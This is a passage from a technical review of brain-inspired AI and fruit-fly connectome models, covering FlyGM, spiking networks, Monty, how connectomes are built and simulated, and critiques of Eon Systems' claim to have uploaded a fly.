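where λᵢ is the amount of variation in direction i. If activity varies equally in ten directions, PR is 10; if it varies in only one, PR is 1. After training on Sudoku, the slow module's PR was about 90 and the fast module's about 30, a ratio of 3.0. In the mouse cortex, the corresponding ratio between higher and lower areas is about 2.25. An untrained HRM showed no such difference, so the pattern was a product of learning. The paper admits that this evidence is only correlational. TRM's success with a single network makes it unlikely that the pattern explains HRM's scores.

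These programs are still specialized. In Jolicoeur-Martineau's comparison, Grok 4, a large language model, scored 66.7% on ARC-AGI-1. The version of TRM that did best at Sudoku solved none of the mazes. Still, the two papers show that a very small network can do well on such puzzles if it can revise its answers.

### The fly's wiring as a controller

HRM borrows a general idea about timing. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, borrow an actual wiring diagram. They used the fly's connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which and through how many synapses, as the architecture of a controller called FlyGM. It controls a simulated fly with a realistic body. At each moment it does the following:

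1. A small network compresses 1,253 measurements, such as joint angles, touch and low-resolution vision, into 32 numbers and passes them to the brain's sensory neurons.
2. Each neuron adds up the states of the neurons that connect to it, multiplying each by the number of synapses between them. Inhibitory connections count as negative.
3. A second small network, which all the neurons share, turns each neuron's total into its new state. It also uses a few trainable numbers specific to that neuron.
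4. A third network reads the neurons that carry signals out of the brain and sets 59 controls, most of which move the body's joints.

Jin and colleagues first trained FlyGM to imitate an ordinary network that could already control the body, then improved it with reinforcement learning. They took only the connections and their strengths from the fly. Training determined everything else, including how the neurons process their input and how the brain communicates with the body.

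FlyGM learned to walk and turn, and a version trained separately learned to fly. To find out whether the fly's wiring helped, Jin and colleagues trained several rival controllers. In the most relevant one, they shuffled the connections but kept the number of inputs and outputs of every neuron. The table gives the average error in the simulated fly's heading, in degrees:

| Controller | Walking straight at 2 cm/s | Turning sharply at 3 cm/s |
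|---|---|---|
| FlyGM | 4.96 | 8.29 |
| FlyGM with connections of equal strength | 4.91 | 11.00 |
| Rewired network | 7.84 | 13.55 |
| Ordinary network | 6.76 | 13.90 |
| Random network | 12.11 | 125.36 |

The rewired network differed from FlyGM in more than its wiring, which weakens what at first looks like the best evidence so far that copying biology can improve a controller. Jin and colleagues gave all the rewired network's connections a strength of 1, whereas FlyGM used real synapse counts and distinguished excitation from inhibition. When FlyGM was also given equal strengths, its lead over the rewired network on sharp turns fell from 5.3 degrees to 2.6, so about half of the apparent benefit of the wiring on this task came from the strengths and signs. Its lead when walking straight did not shrink. A fairer control would shuffle the connections along with their real strengths.

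Another reason for caution is that FlyGM treats the neurotransmitter glutamate as excitatory. Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?*, treat it as inhibitory, as earlier models of the whole fly brain did. If FlyGM has the sign of many connections wrong and still walks well, training must be compensating for much of the error. Guan and colleagues also cite a study in which a worm's connectome, with trained links to the body, made a simulated fly walk realistically. Good walking alone is therefore very weak evidence that a controller needs the fly's wiring.

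### When the advantage of real wiring disappears

*Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (Dhiman, 2026) shows how easily such a comparison can mislead. The network it tests follows the wiring of part of the fly's visual system, with 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections. Its task is to report which way an edge is moving.

The first comparison between the real wiring and random wiring with the same number of connections gave the real wiring an advantage, because both networks started with weights from a network already trained on it. After five training steps, the real wiring's loss was 0.51, against 0.70 for the random wiring, and its neurons were only about a third as active, which would save energy in an animal.

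Dhiman then removed the unfair advantages one at a time. When both networks started from the same untrained weights, the difference in loss fell from 0.18 to almost zero, though the real network was still slightly less active. Finally, Dhiman compared the real network with one rewired so that each neuron kept its number of inputs and outputs. The rewiring program repeatedly picks two connections, say from a to b and from c to d, and swaps their targets, so that a connects to d and c to b. Against this control, the real network was instead slightly more active. Five networks rewired this way gave similar results.

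This is a good warning about how to choose a control, but weak evidence that the fly's wiring is useless for learning. Dhiman trained the networks for only five or ten steps on a single task, and the losses in the fair comparisons were all around 0.5. If the loss is averaged over the two coordinates of the direction, a network that always output (0, 0) would score exactly 0.5, so these networks may have learned almost nothing. The rewiring also left at least two-thirds of the connections where they were, because the program made only 250,000 swaps, each affecting two connections.

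The results of Dhiman and of Jin and colleagues are therefore easier to reconcile than they look. FlyGM trained for much longer, and its advantage might appear only after a network has learned something. Or much of that advantage might disappear if the rewired controller had realistic connection strengths. A good test would rewire the network completely, keep the connection strengths and train every version until it stopped improving. Guan and colleagues kept the strengths in an untrained model of the fly's nerve cord and found that the real wiring coordinated opposing muscles better than any rewired version. That suggests that the wiring is useful for controlling a fly's legs, though not that it would help a machine learn other tasks.

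### Networks that spike

FlyGM's neurons exchange graded numbers. Other engineers think spikes themselves matter, mainly because a silent neuron needn't use much energy. The usual model of a spiking neuron is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which adds up its input, gradually loses what it has accumulated, and fires when the total v reaches a threshold θ.

Spikes make training difficult. If u = v − θ, the output S is 1 when u is at least 0 and 0 otherwise. The derivative of the loss L that gradient descent needs is then a product of three terms:

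∂L/∂w = ∂L/∂S × ∂S/∂u × ∂u/∂w.

A slight change in u almost never changes whether a neuron fires, so the middle term is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is undefined. The whole product is then zero and gives the program no information about which way to move the weight.

Engineers get round this with a surrogate gradient. The neuron still fires all-or-nothing spikes when the network runs, but when the program calculates gradients, it replaces the middle term with the slope of a smooth curve. One common choice is

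1 / (1 + (πu)²).

This gives 0.91 for a neuron that has just missed its threshold (u = −0.1) and 0.09 for one that was nowhere near firing (u = −1). Training therefore mostly adjusts neurons that a small change could switch between firing and not firing. The gradient is technically wrong, but it is often good enough to learn from.

In the fly experiment, Jin and colleagues also trained a spiking controller, using a surrogate gradient of this type in place of the ordinary network's smooth functions, but it never learned to walk steadily. Its best average reward was about 35, compared with 334 for FlyGM, and its heading was off by 95 degrees or more in every condition. The simulated fly fell over immediately when commanded to turn.

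Jin and colleagues conclude that realistic neurons can't make up for unrealistic wiring. A simpler explanation is that the network had only one time step per decision, so each spiking unit could send only a 0 or a 1, while units in the ordinary network could send any number. Brains can convey finer detail through the rate and timing of many spikes. The spiking network was also only one baseline in a paper about something else, and a team specialising in such networks might have done better.

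Spiking language models have had more success. In 2025 a group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences built SpikingBrain-7B by converting an ordinary open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and training it further. The group reported that the new model kept roughly 90% of the original's benchmark performance and began answering a 4-million-token input over 100 times sooner. But the speedup comes mainly from a form of attention that needs less computation, which engineers can use without spikes. The group ran the model on conventional graphics processors, so it could only estimate the energy savings from spiking.

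Results on neuromorphic hardware are more modest. Also in 2025, researchers adapted a language model with 370 million weights to Loihi 2, Intel's experimental neuromorphic chip. In preliminary tests, it ran up to three times as fast as transformers running on a small graphics processor and used about half the energy. The researchers had changed both the model and the chip, so the chip may not account for all of the improvement. Halving the energy is useful but falls far short of closing the gap between computers and brains, and the model was tiny by current standards.

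### Monty and its household objects

The Thousand Brains Project, a non-profit that grew out of Numenta, is turning Hawkins's theory of cortical columns into software called Monty, named after Vernon Mountcastle. Each of Monty's learning modules corresponds to a column. It learns objects through a moving sensor and votes with the other modules on what they are.

In 2025 Monty's developers tested it on 77 simulated household objects, such as mugs and tools. Monty had to name each object and work out which way it was facing. The developers reported that it learned from few views and with much less computation than a standard image-recognition network. It could also learn new objects one after another without forgetting the old ones, which critics say language models can't do.

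The brain-like parts do seem to contribute here. Sharing conclusions between modules reduced the number of movements Monty needed, as Hawkins's theory predicts. Because Monty stores each object as a separate model, learning a new one does not damage the others. But the task suits this design very well. Household objects have fixed shapes, and the simulator gives Monty the exact position of its sensor, which an animal has to work out for itself. These tests do not evaluate Hawkins's more ambitious claim that the same mechanism can handle mathematics or language.

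### Fails, untested at scale, or works for another reason

HRM is the clearest case of a design that works for reasons other than its brain-inspired structure. Its scores were largely real, but they came mostly from repeated correction and from training on the test puzzles' examples. A network without the slow and fast modules did better. The spiking fly controller failed, but one badly matched attempt is weak evidence against spiking networks in general.

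Nobody has tested Monty or neuromorphic hardware for language models at scale. Both work on small problems and might or might not work on large ones. FlyGM is harder to classify, because its advantage over rewired networks could still come from something other than its wiring.

None of these results shows that a part copied from the brain gives a machine a general ability that other designs lack. That counts against the claim that brain-inspired design is the fastest route to AGI, but only slightly, because these projects are small. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained TRM for the ARC puzzles in about three days on four graphics processors. Companies have spent far more on transformers, and nobody knows how well the alternatives would perform with the same resources.

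## How a fruit-fly brain model is built and run

FlyGM used the fly's wiring to control a simulated body, but training determined what its neurons did with their input. Neuroscientists also use connectomes to predict what the fly's own neurons do. For that, they need to know which neurons connect, how strong each connection is, whether it excites or inhibits, and how a neuron responds to its total input. A connectome shows the first directly and gives useful clues to the second and third. Modellers have to take everything else from other experiments or guess it.

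### From a dead fly to a wiring diagram

To make a connectome, researchers preserve the brain chemically, remove it from the fly, cut it into thin slices and photograph every slice with an electron microscope. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* describes how a large team did this for BANC ("Brain And Nerve Cord"), which maps the central nervous system of one female fly. The team cut 7,010 slices, each 45 nanometres thick, and imaged them at 4 by 4 nanometres per pixel. The gap between two neurons at a synapse is only 10 to 20 nanometres wide, so a much coarser image would not show it.

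A computer aligns the images to form a three-dimensional volume. Convolutional networks then trace each cell from slice to slice. People have to find and correct the networks' mistakes, such as losing a thin branch or joining two neurons together. For BANC, 155 proofreaders did about 38.6 person-years of work over three and a half years. In *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024) report about 33 person-years for FlyWire, a connectome of another female fly's brain. As a check, proofreaders went over 826 of FlyWire's neurons again. The old and new versions had an agreement score of 99.2% by volume.

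Other neural networks detect synapses. In flies, one sending site usually faces several receiving sites, and researchers count each pair as a separate synapse. FlyWire's software detected about 130 million synapses, but only 54.5 million appear in the wiring diagram, because both ends have to belong to a proofread neuron. Dorkenwald and colleagues could assign 94% of the sending sites to a neuron but only 45% of the receiving sites. Most of the unassigned receiving sites are on thin twigs that nobody has reattached yet. BANC is less complete, with the cells on both sides identified for only 18% of its synapses.

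Missing synapses are unlikely to erase an important connection, because important connections usually consist of many synapses. If each synapse independently had a 42% chance of ending up in the diagram, which is FlyWire's average, a connection with one synapse would be missing 58% of the time, but a connection with ten would be missing only about 0.4% of the time (0.58¹⁰). The true figure is probably higher, since losing one twig can remove several synapses of the same connection. The software also reports some synapses that don't exist, so Dorkenwald and colleagues ignore connections with fewer than five synapses in most of their analyses.

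The last step is to work out which neurons excite others and which inhibit them. This depends mainly on the neurotransmitter, the chemical a neuron releases, but electron microscope images don't show the transmitter directly (*Connectome-driven neural inventory of a complete visual system*). Eckstein, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *Neurotransmitter classification from electron microscopy images at synaptic sites in Drosophila melanogaster*, used machine learning to predict it from the appearance of the tissue around each sending site. FlyWire combines the predictions for all of a neuron's synapses and assigns the neuron one of six transmitters, so a mistake about one synapse rarely matters. However, the method assumes that each neuron releases only one of these chemicals, and some fly neurons release more.

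### Three fly connectomes

FlyWire stops at the neck, so it omits the ventral nerve cord, which corresponds to our spinal cord. The cord has about 20,000 neurons, including those that move the legs and wings. About 1,300 descending neurons carry commands from the brain to the cord, and about 1,800 ascending neurons carry signals back. BANC and a third connectome, MaleCNS, include the brain, the cord and the neurons that connect them.

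| Connectome | What it covers | Neurons | Synapses in the diagram | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlyWire | Brain of a female | 139,255 | 54.5 million | Nature, October 2024 |
| BANC | Brain and nerve cord of a female | 155,916 | 41.8 million | Nature, June 2026 |
| MaleCNS | Brain and nerve cord of a male | 166,700 | 124 million | Version 1.0 of the data released |

The synapse count for BANC and both counts for MaleCNS come from Muñoz Arias (2026), who simulated the two connectomes in *The cyborg fly*. MaleCNS has three times as many synapses as BANC, but much of the difference probably comes from how completely each team reconstructed the neurons' thin twigs, rather than from a difference between males and females. Because of this difference in counts, Muñoz Arias had to make each synapse about a third weaker in MaleCNS than in BANC to stop activity from spreading too widely.

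None of the three connectomes covers everything. BANC and MaleCNS both lack the lamina, the first layer of visual processing behind the eye, which FlyWire includes. Rachel Wilson, one of the neurobiologists behind BANC, still considers its link to the body a big advance. In The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*, she compares earlier connectomes to "a brain in a vat".

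Each connectome also comes from a single animal. Dorkenwald and colleagues report that FlyWire largely agrees with an earlier map of part of another female's brain in the number of cells of each type and in the strong connections. One fly's wiring is therefore a good guide to another's, with some exceptions. For example, the main neurons of the mushroom body, which flies need to learn and remember smells, vary a lot between individuals.

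### A whole brain with one free parameter

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned a version of FlyWire with 127,400 neurons into a working model of the brain. *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* reports that this version was about 80% complete in the optic lobes, which process vision, and that most of the missing neurons were light-sensitive cells in the eye.

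Every neuron in the model is the same leaky integrate-and-fire unit. It has a voltage v, which rests at v₀ = −52 millivolts (mV), and an input g, also in millivolts, which combines the effects of all recent spikes from other neurons. Two equations describe how these change:

τ_m dv/dt = v₀ − v + g

τ_s dg/dt = −g

The first equation pulls the voltage towards v₀ + g, with a time constant τ_m of 20 milliseconds. The second makes the input die away, with a time constant τ_s of 5 milliseconds. The rest of the model is a short list of rules:

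1. If v reaches −45 mV, the neuron fires. Its voltage returns to −52 mV, its input returns to zero, and it can't fire again for 2.2 milliseconds.
2. After a delay of 1.8 milliseconds, the spike changes the input g of every neuron it reaches by 0.275 mV times the number of synapses between the two.
3. The change is positive if the sending neuron releases acetylcholine and negative if it releases GABA or glutamate. Neurons that release dopamine, serotonin or octopamine also count as excitatory, which is a crude simplification.

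Shiu and colleagues took all these numbers from earlier experiments and models, except the 0.275 mV per synapse. They chose that value so that stimulating the fly's sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second would make the motor neuron MN9 fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts the largest segment of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube.

A worked example shows how hard it is to make one of these neurons fire. Suppose a resting neuron receives a single burst of excitation that raises its input from zero to g₀. The input immediately starts to decay while the voltage is still climbing towards it. Solving the equations gives

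v − v₀ = (g₀/3)(e^(−t/20) − e^(−t/5)),

with t in milliseconds. This is greatest after about 9.2 milliseconds, when it equals 0.16 g₀, so the voltage rises by only about a sixth of the initial input. The neuron needs a rise of 7 mV to fire, so g₀ must be about 44 mV. At 0.275 mV each, that takes about 160 synapses acting at once.

Very few pairs of neurons have that many synapses between them. FlyWire contains 2.7 million connections with at least five synapses, and only about 16,000 of these have more than 100. A single spike therefore almost never makes a resting neuron fire. Many neurons have to fire together, or a few have to fire repeatedly. For instance, if the sending neurons each fire 100 times a second, about 50 synapses are enough to keep the average input at 7 mV.

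### What the model got right about feeding and grooming

Neurons in the model fire only after an experimenter stimulates some of them. Shiu and colleagues made selected sensory neurons fire at random times, at a chosen average rate, and recorded which other neurons responded over one simulated second. They repeated each experiment 30 times. They began with feeding because its sensory and motor neurons are both in the head, so FlyWire contains the whole circuit.

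When the researchers stimulated the sugar-sensing neurons on one side, between 45 and 455 neurons responded, depending on the stimulation rate. These included MN9, which responded more strongly on the opposite side. This fits the behaviour of real flies, which curve the proboscis towards food. MN9 became strongly active in every run with the real wiring, but in only one of 100 runs with randomly shuffled connection strengths. This is good evidence that the result depends on the connectome, though shuffling is a crude control because it also destroys broad patterns that many different wirings might share.

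The largest test involved 106 types of neuron in the fly's feeding area. Shiu and colleagues used the model to predict which types would activate MN9, then switched on each type with light in genetically modified flies. Ten of the 11 types the model picked made flies extend this segment of the proboscis, as did four of the other 95. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. But because most types have no effect, predicting "no" for every type would have been right about 87% of them. A better measure of the model's success is that it found 10 of the 14 types that do have an effect, with only one false alarm.

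The model's most impressive predictions were about things nobody knew. Researchers had previously suggested that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracts flies to weak salt. In the model, these neurons inhibited MN9, but less strongly than bitter-sensing neurons did. Activating them in real flies made fewer flies extend the proboscis to weak sugar. With strong sugar, activating the bitter-sensing neurons still stopped the response, but activating Ir94e neurons didn't, as the model predicted. In the model, sugar and water also shared much of a pathway, and real flies with silenced sugar-sensing neurons did respond less to water.

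Grooming was a more independent test, because Shiu and colleagues had set the model's free parameter using the feeding circuit. A fly cleans its antennae when neurons there detect movement. When the researchers stimulated 147 of these neurons in the model, it identified all four types of neuron that earlier experiments had linked to this behaviour. Two groups of touch-sensitive cells connect to the same neuron in the grooming circuit, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. Surprisingly, the model predicted that only the first group would activate this neuron strongly, and recordings from living flies confirmed it. In the model, the second group fails because it also excites three inhibitory neurons that cancel its effect, but nobody has tested that explanation in a fly.

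Of 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could check, 91% were correct, or 84% without the large test of feeding neurons. Accuracy stayed at 85% or more when they made every synapse 30% stronger or weaker. Treating glutamate as excitatory, as FlyGM does, had a much larger effect. Bitter and Ir94e neurons no longer inhibited feeding in the model, and the share of false alarms in the large test rose from 1% to 16%.

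Some of the failures follow from the model's design. A neuron type called Phantom triggers feeding in real flies, apparently by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. The second neuron is already silent in the model, so inhibiting it changes nothing. Shiu and colleagues don't expect the model's exact firing rates to be accurate, and they rely on broad differences between conditions. They have still shown that synapse counts and predicted transmitters are enough to work out a surprising amount about simple responses.

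Muñoz Arias independently repeated the sugar experiment with new software. At 100 input spikes a second, MN9 fired at 66.5 spikes a second, compared with 67.0 in the original. The same experiment on the BANC connectome gave a response about half as large. This suggests that the equations are easy to reproduce, but that the strength of a response depends a lot on the connectome used.

### Training what the connectome leaves out

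Shiu and colleagues gave all neurons the same properties. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues instead tried to infer the properties of different neurons from what the circuit does. Their network had 45,669 neurons of 64 cell types, covering the part of the visual system that detects motion. Dhiman later compared this network with rewired versions.

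Many neurons in this part of the brain don't fire spikes, so each unit in the model has a voltage V that changes smoothly:

τ dV/dt = V_rest − V + Σ wⱼ max(0, Vⱼ) + light

The sum covers all neurons j that connect to this one, and the last term applies only to light-sensitive cells. Each weight wⱼ is the number of synapses times the strength per synapse, with a plus or minus sign. The connectome provides the number of synapses, and data on transmitters and receptors determine the sign. The unknowns are τ and V_rest for each cell type and the strength per synapse for each pair of connected types. There are 734 of these unknowns, compared with well over a million without the connectome.

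To find these numbers, Lappalainen and colleagues trained the model by gradient descent on a task that the real circuit is thought to perform: estimating how each part of the picture is moving in video clips. A small additional network decoded the estimate from the neurons' activity. It received the activity from only one moment at a time, so it couldn't detect motion by itself, and the model's own neurons had to combine information over time. In Marr's terms, the researchers knew the wiring at the bottom level, assumed the purpose at the top, and used training to find an algorithm that fits both.

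The researchers trained 50 versions of the model and compared the ten best with recordings from 26 earlier studies, none of which they had used in training. Some neurons in the fly's visual system respond to light getting brighter and others to light getting darker. Experiments had established the preference of 32 types, and the ten models' typical prediction was right for all 32. The models also correctly identified two groups of cells, T4 and T5, as the fly's motion detectors, each with four subtypes that respond to four different directions.

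Predicting neural activity well required both the real wiring and training on the task. Models with the real wiring but random values for the unknown parameters still predicted which cells prefer brighter or darker light, but they were poor at predicting how cells respond to the direction of motion. Models given only the connections between cell types, without the detailed connections between individual cells, predicted neural activity poorly even after training.

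The wiring and the task, even together, don't always determine how a neuron works. The subtype T4c responds to upward motion in real flies. Among the 50 trained models, T4c cells preferred upward motion in one cluster, preferred downward motion in another, and had no preference in a third. The upward cluster did best at the task, but its average error was only 0.4% lower than the downward cluster's. In a harder case, training might easily have favoured the wrong answer. But the clusters also differed in how two other cell types responded to light, so a single recording from one of these cells could rule out many of the wrong models.

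Lappalainen and colleagues' method can capture differences between neurons that Shiu's model ignores, but it requires researchers to know what a circuit is for. That requirement is reasonable for motion detection, which neuroscientists have studied for decades, but it would be much harder to meet for the whole brain, which does many things at once.

### How much computing a fly brain needs

Running either model takes very little computing power by current standards. Simulations of Shiu's model typically advance in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, or 10,000 steps per simulated second. Updating about 130,000 neurons at each step takes about 1.3 billion updates per simulated second. If each update takes about eight arithmetic operations, the total is roughly 10 billion operations.

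Synapses add little computation, because the program processes a connection only when the sending neuron fires. The model combines all the synapses between each pair of neurons into one connection, which gives about 15 million connections in total. If every neuron fired once a second, the program would make 15 million additions a second, about 0.15% of the arithmetic operations it does for the neurons. A modern graphics processor can do tens of trillions of operations a second, thousands of times more than the whole model needs.

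In practice, programs run far below this theoretical speed, mainly because they fetch data from scattered places in memory. Shiu and colleagues took about five minutes on one processor thread to simulate each second. A group at Sandia National Laboratories later ran the sugar experiment in the same simulator, Brian 2, in 4.4 seconds, so most of the original five minutes must have been due to the machine or the way the simulation was set up.

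To find out whether neuromorphic hardware could do better, the Sandia group fitted the complete FlyWire model onto 12 of Intel's Loihi 2 chips (Wang, Theilman and colleagues, 2025, *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*). These chips have many small cores, each with its own memory, and the model used 1,440 cores. The hard part was the fly's uneven wiring. Most neurons have a modest number of inputs, but one has 10,356, and each core has only 128 kilobytes of memory for synapses.

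The solution was to store each strength only once per receiving neuron. If 500 neurons connect to the same target with a strength of 1, they can share a single entry in the memory of the target's core. This reduced the largest number of entries for any neuron from 10,356 to 165. Sharing works because connections in this model never change. In a model that learned, two connections that started with equal strengths might diverge and could then no longer share an entry.

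The table compares how long each system took to simulate one second in steps of 0.1 milliseconds. For all rows except the first, Wang and colleagues made every neuron fire at random at a fixed average rate.

| Average spikes per neuron per second | Brian 2 | 12 Loihi 2 chips |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.1 (sugar experiment) | 4.4 s | 0.054 s |
| 5 | 10.7 s | 0.95 s |
| 10 | 11.5 s | 1.7 s |
| 40 | 14.0 s | 5.8 s |

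In the sugar experiment, the chips ran about 80 times faster than Brian 2 and 19 times faster than a living fly. But only about 0.3% of the model's neurons were active, which suits hardware that computes mainly when neurons fire. At ten spikes a second per neuron, the chips were slower than real time. The group also had to simplify the input to the sugar neurons and limit the strongest 0.007% of connections, which slightly changed some firing rates.

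Wang and colleagues argue that such chips will matter more for mammalian brains, which have vastly more neurons. The chips are convenient for fly models but not essential, since a single graphics processor can already simulate an insect-sized nervous system, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu. Even if a more realistic neuron took 1,000 times as much arithmetic as Shiu's, a fly brain would need about 10 trillion operations a second, which is within the theoretical capacity of one such processor. Zanichelli and colleagues think data is a more fundamental limit than processing power, since a wiring diagram leaves out much of what determines how neurons behave.

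## Tests of whether the fly's wiring produces its behaviour

In early March 2026 Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder of the San Francisco company Eon Systems, posted a video of a simulated fruit fly that walked towards food, stopped to clean itself and then ate. According to Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*, he called it the "world's first embodiment of a whole-brain emulation that produces multiple behaviors". A couple of days later Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, seemed to confirm that the company had uploaded a fly, according to Carboncopies, a non-profit that works on brain emulation.

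An emulation has to work like the original internally. Whether it does depends on which parts of the system produced the movements, and a video can't show that.

### Eon's fly

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), a technical post from 10 March, explains how the parts fit together. The brain is Shiu's model, and the body is NeuroMechFly, an existing physics model with 87 joints. They run in a loop:

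1. Events in the virtual world activate particular sensory neurons. Sugar on the legs or proboscis activates taste neurons, and virtual dust activates touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae.
2. The brain model calculates the next 15 milliseconds of activity.
3. A program reads a few of the brain's output neurons and converts their activity into simple commands, such as a speed or a turn.
4. Separate controllers carry out the commands for 15 milliseconds. The body's new position changes what the fly senses, and the loop starts again.

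The descending neuron oDN1 set the fly's walking speed, and two others, DNa01 and DNa02, set its turning. Antennal descending neurons started grooming. MN9, the motor neuron Shiu and colleagues had used to tune their model, started feeding. Controllers that engineers had trained to imitate real flies, rather than any of these neurons, determined how the six legs moved in the right order.

Eon Systems compares this to driving a car, where you can predict a lot about where the car will go from the positions of the steering wheel, accelerator and brake, without simulating the engine. The comparison is fair, but it also means that walking, the most lifelike part of the video, depended least on the connectome. The brain model's role was to turn taste and touch into commands, and Shiu and colleagues had already shown, without a simulated body, that it could do this for feeding and grooming.

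Eon's engineers also set the links between the brain model and the body by hand, deciding how strongly a given touch should activate the sensory neurons and how much a given descending neuron should change the fly's speed. They fed the output of Lappalainen's visual system model into the brain model, but the post calls this activity "decorative" because it hardly affects what the fly does. An approaching object activates the brain model's escape neurons, but the body doesn't flee.

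Eon also acknowledges in the post that the system uses only a handful of the fly's descending neurons and has no nerve cord. It leaves out hunger, hormones and learning, so the simulated fly responds to sugar the same way whether or not it has just eaten. Eon says nobody should yet take the result as proof that wiring alone can produce all of a fly's behaviour.

Philip Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, conceded in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that "this is not a full blown copy of a fly", and said he would rather call it a digital twin or an embodied model. Kenneth Hayworth, who advises Eon, says in Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* that he had told the company not to claim it had uploaded a fly unless it had very good evidence. According to Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*, the technical details only strengthened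 neuroscientists' objections.

The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported in March that Eon had published the code for the brain model, which was already public, but not the code that connects the model to the body. Outsiders therefore could not easily check that connection, which was the new part of the work. Srinivas Turaga, who leads a research group at the Janelia Research Campus, told The Transmitter that any random network connected to NeuroMechFly in this way might produce a walking fly.

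### A worm's brain in a fly's body

About two weeks after Eon's announcement, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, connected a simulated fly body to the connectome of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. They kept the connections between the worm's neurons fixed and linked the fly's joint sensors to the worm's sensory neurons at random. Then they used reinforcement learning to train another network, a decoder, to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces at the fly's joints. The training rewarded movements that matched recordings of real flies.

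The resulting model walked realistically, even though a worm has no legs and its whole nervous system has fewer neurons than a fly uses just to move its legs. Only the decoder learned, and it seems to have needed little from the worm's brain except varied activity that changed as the legs moved.

How much a realistic walk should raise anyone's confidence in a model depends on this ratio:

P(realistic walk, if the wiring is right) / P(realistic walk, if the wiring is wrong)

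If training can produce a realistic walk with almost any wiring, both probabilities are close to 1, and so is their ratio. Seeing the walk should then hardly change anyone's mind about the wiring.

Eon's fly is a slightly different case. The Transmitter reports that Eon used deep reinforcement learning to join the parts, but Eon's post says that it chose the links between the brain and the controllers by hand. A fixed link can't learn to compensate for the wrong brain the way the sphinx's decoder did. But Eon's controllers could already make the body walk, so any network that made oDN1 fire would have set the fly walking.

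The journal eLife published *The digital sphinx* with three reviews. The reviewers agreed with the warning but found the experiment too limited. Brunton's team claimed that a random network would have worked as well as the worm's, but had not tried one. One reviewer asked them to test a random network and to shuffle the worm's connections. Another doubted that the model was "scientifically meaningless", because worms and flies both have circuits that produce rhythms, and the decoder might have turned a real rhythm from the worm's circuits into steps. This reviewer suspected that it would be harder to get other behaviour, such as navigating by sight, from a worm's brain.

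The same reviewer asked how the team could have discovered that the model was useless if they had not known it from the start. The question became more pressing in September 2026, when people responded to the release of the MaleCNS connectome by posting videos of "fly brains" playing video games and controlling a robot. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked for the code behind these demonstrations. Most of those he could check lacked a full loop from the senses to movement. The "fly" playing Beat Saber had been overtrained on one track and could not play others.

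### What a rewired network can test

Dhiman used rewired networks as controls, which partly answers the reviewer's question. If a behaviour persists after rewiring, it does not require the fly's particular wiring.

The result depends on what the shuffling preserves. Suppose a taste neuron connects strongly to a neuron that controls feeding. A crude shuffle might redirect this connection to any neuron, perhaps one that moves a wing. A stricter shuffle would redirect it only to another neuron of the same type. If feeding stops after the crude shuffle but continues after the strict one, feeding depends on which types of neuron connect, not on which individual cells do.

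The number of rewired networks also matters. If the real wiring is nothing special, it is equally likely to take any place when researchers rank it among n rewired networks. The chance that it comes first or last by luck is

2 / (n + 1),

which is one in three for five rewired networks and still almost one in five for ten. A single comparison with a few rewired networks is therefore weak evidence, although it becomes stronger if the result holds in a second connectome.

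Three preprints from the autumn of 2026 used this method on models whose connections nobody had trained.

### Rhythm and coordination in the legs

Guan and colleagues studied the circuits in the nerve cord that move the legs. They simulated about 10,000 neurons from MaleCNS and about as many from MANC, a connectome of another male's nerve cord. In the model, which had no body, they activated two descending neurons that make real flies walk forward and recorded the activity of the motor neurons.

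A leg can swing back and forth only if opposing muscles take turns. To measure this, Guan and colleagues compared 20 pairs of opposing groups of motor neurons and calculated a coordination score:

S = average of G × (−ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the two groups' activity, and G is 1 if both groups' activity varies enough to count and 0 otherwise. A pair that alternates perfectly scores 1, a pair that always contracts together scores −1, and an inactive pair scores 0.

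The study compared each connectome with six families of rewired networks. The loosest family kept only the total number of connections. The strictest also kept each neuron's number of inputs and outputs, and the number of connections between groups when neurons were grouped by leg and developmental origin. Every network, real or rewired, went through the same search of 132 combinations of settings.

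| | MaleCNS | MANC |
|---|---|---|
| Rewired networks with a stronger rhythm than the real one | 19 of 40 | 8 of 30 |
| Coordination score of the real wiring | 0.312 | 0.173 |
| Best coordination score of any rewired network | 0.144 | 0.084 |

Producing a rhythm is a weak test of a connectome model, because many random networks also produce one. Coordination is harder to get from random wiring. Among active pairs, 16 of 17 alternated in the two real networks, compared with about half in the rewired ones. The real networks' coordination scores look low mainly because many of their pairs were inactive.

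Guan and colleagues traced this to an arrangement that the physiologist Charles Sherrington described more than a century ago, in which the pathways that excite one muscle also inhibit its opponent. Both connectomes have this arrangement, but none of the rewired networks do. When the researchers swapped inputs between opposing groups of motor neurons, the score in MaleCNS fell from 0.31 to −0.07, which means opposing muscles tended to contract together. As a control, they swapped inputs within each group, and the score fell much less.

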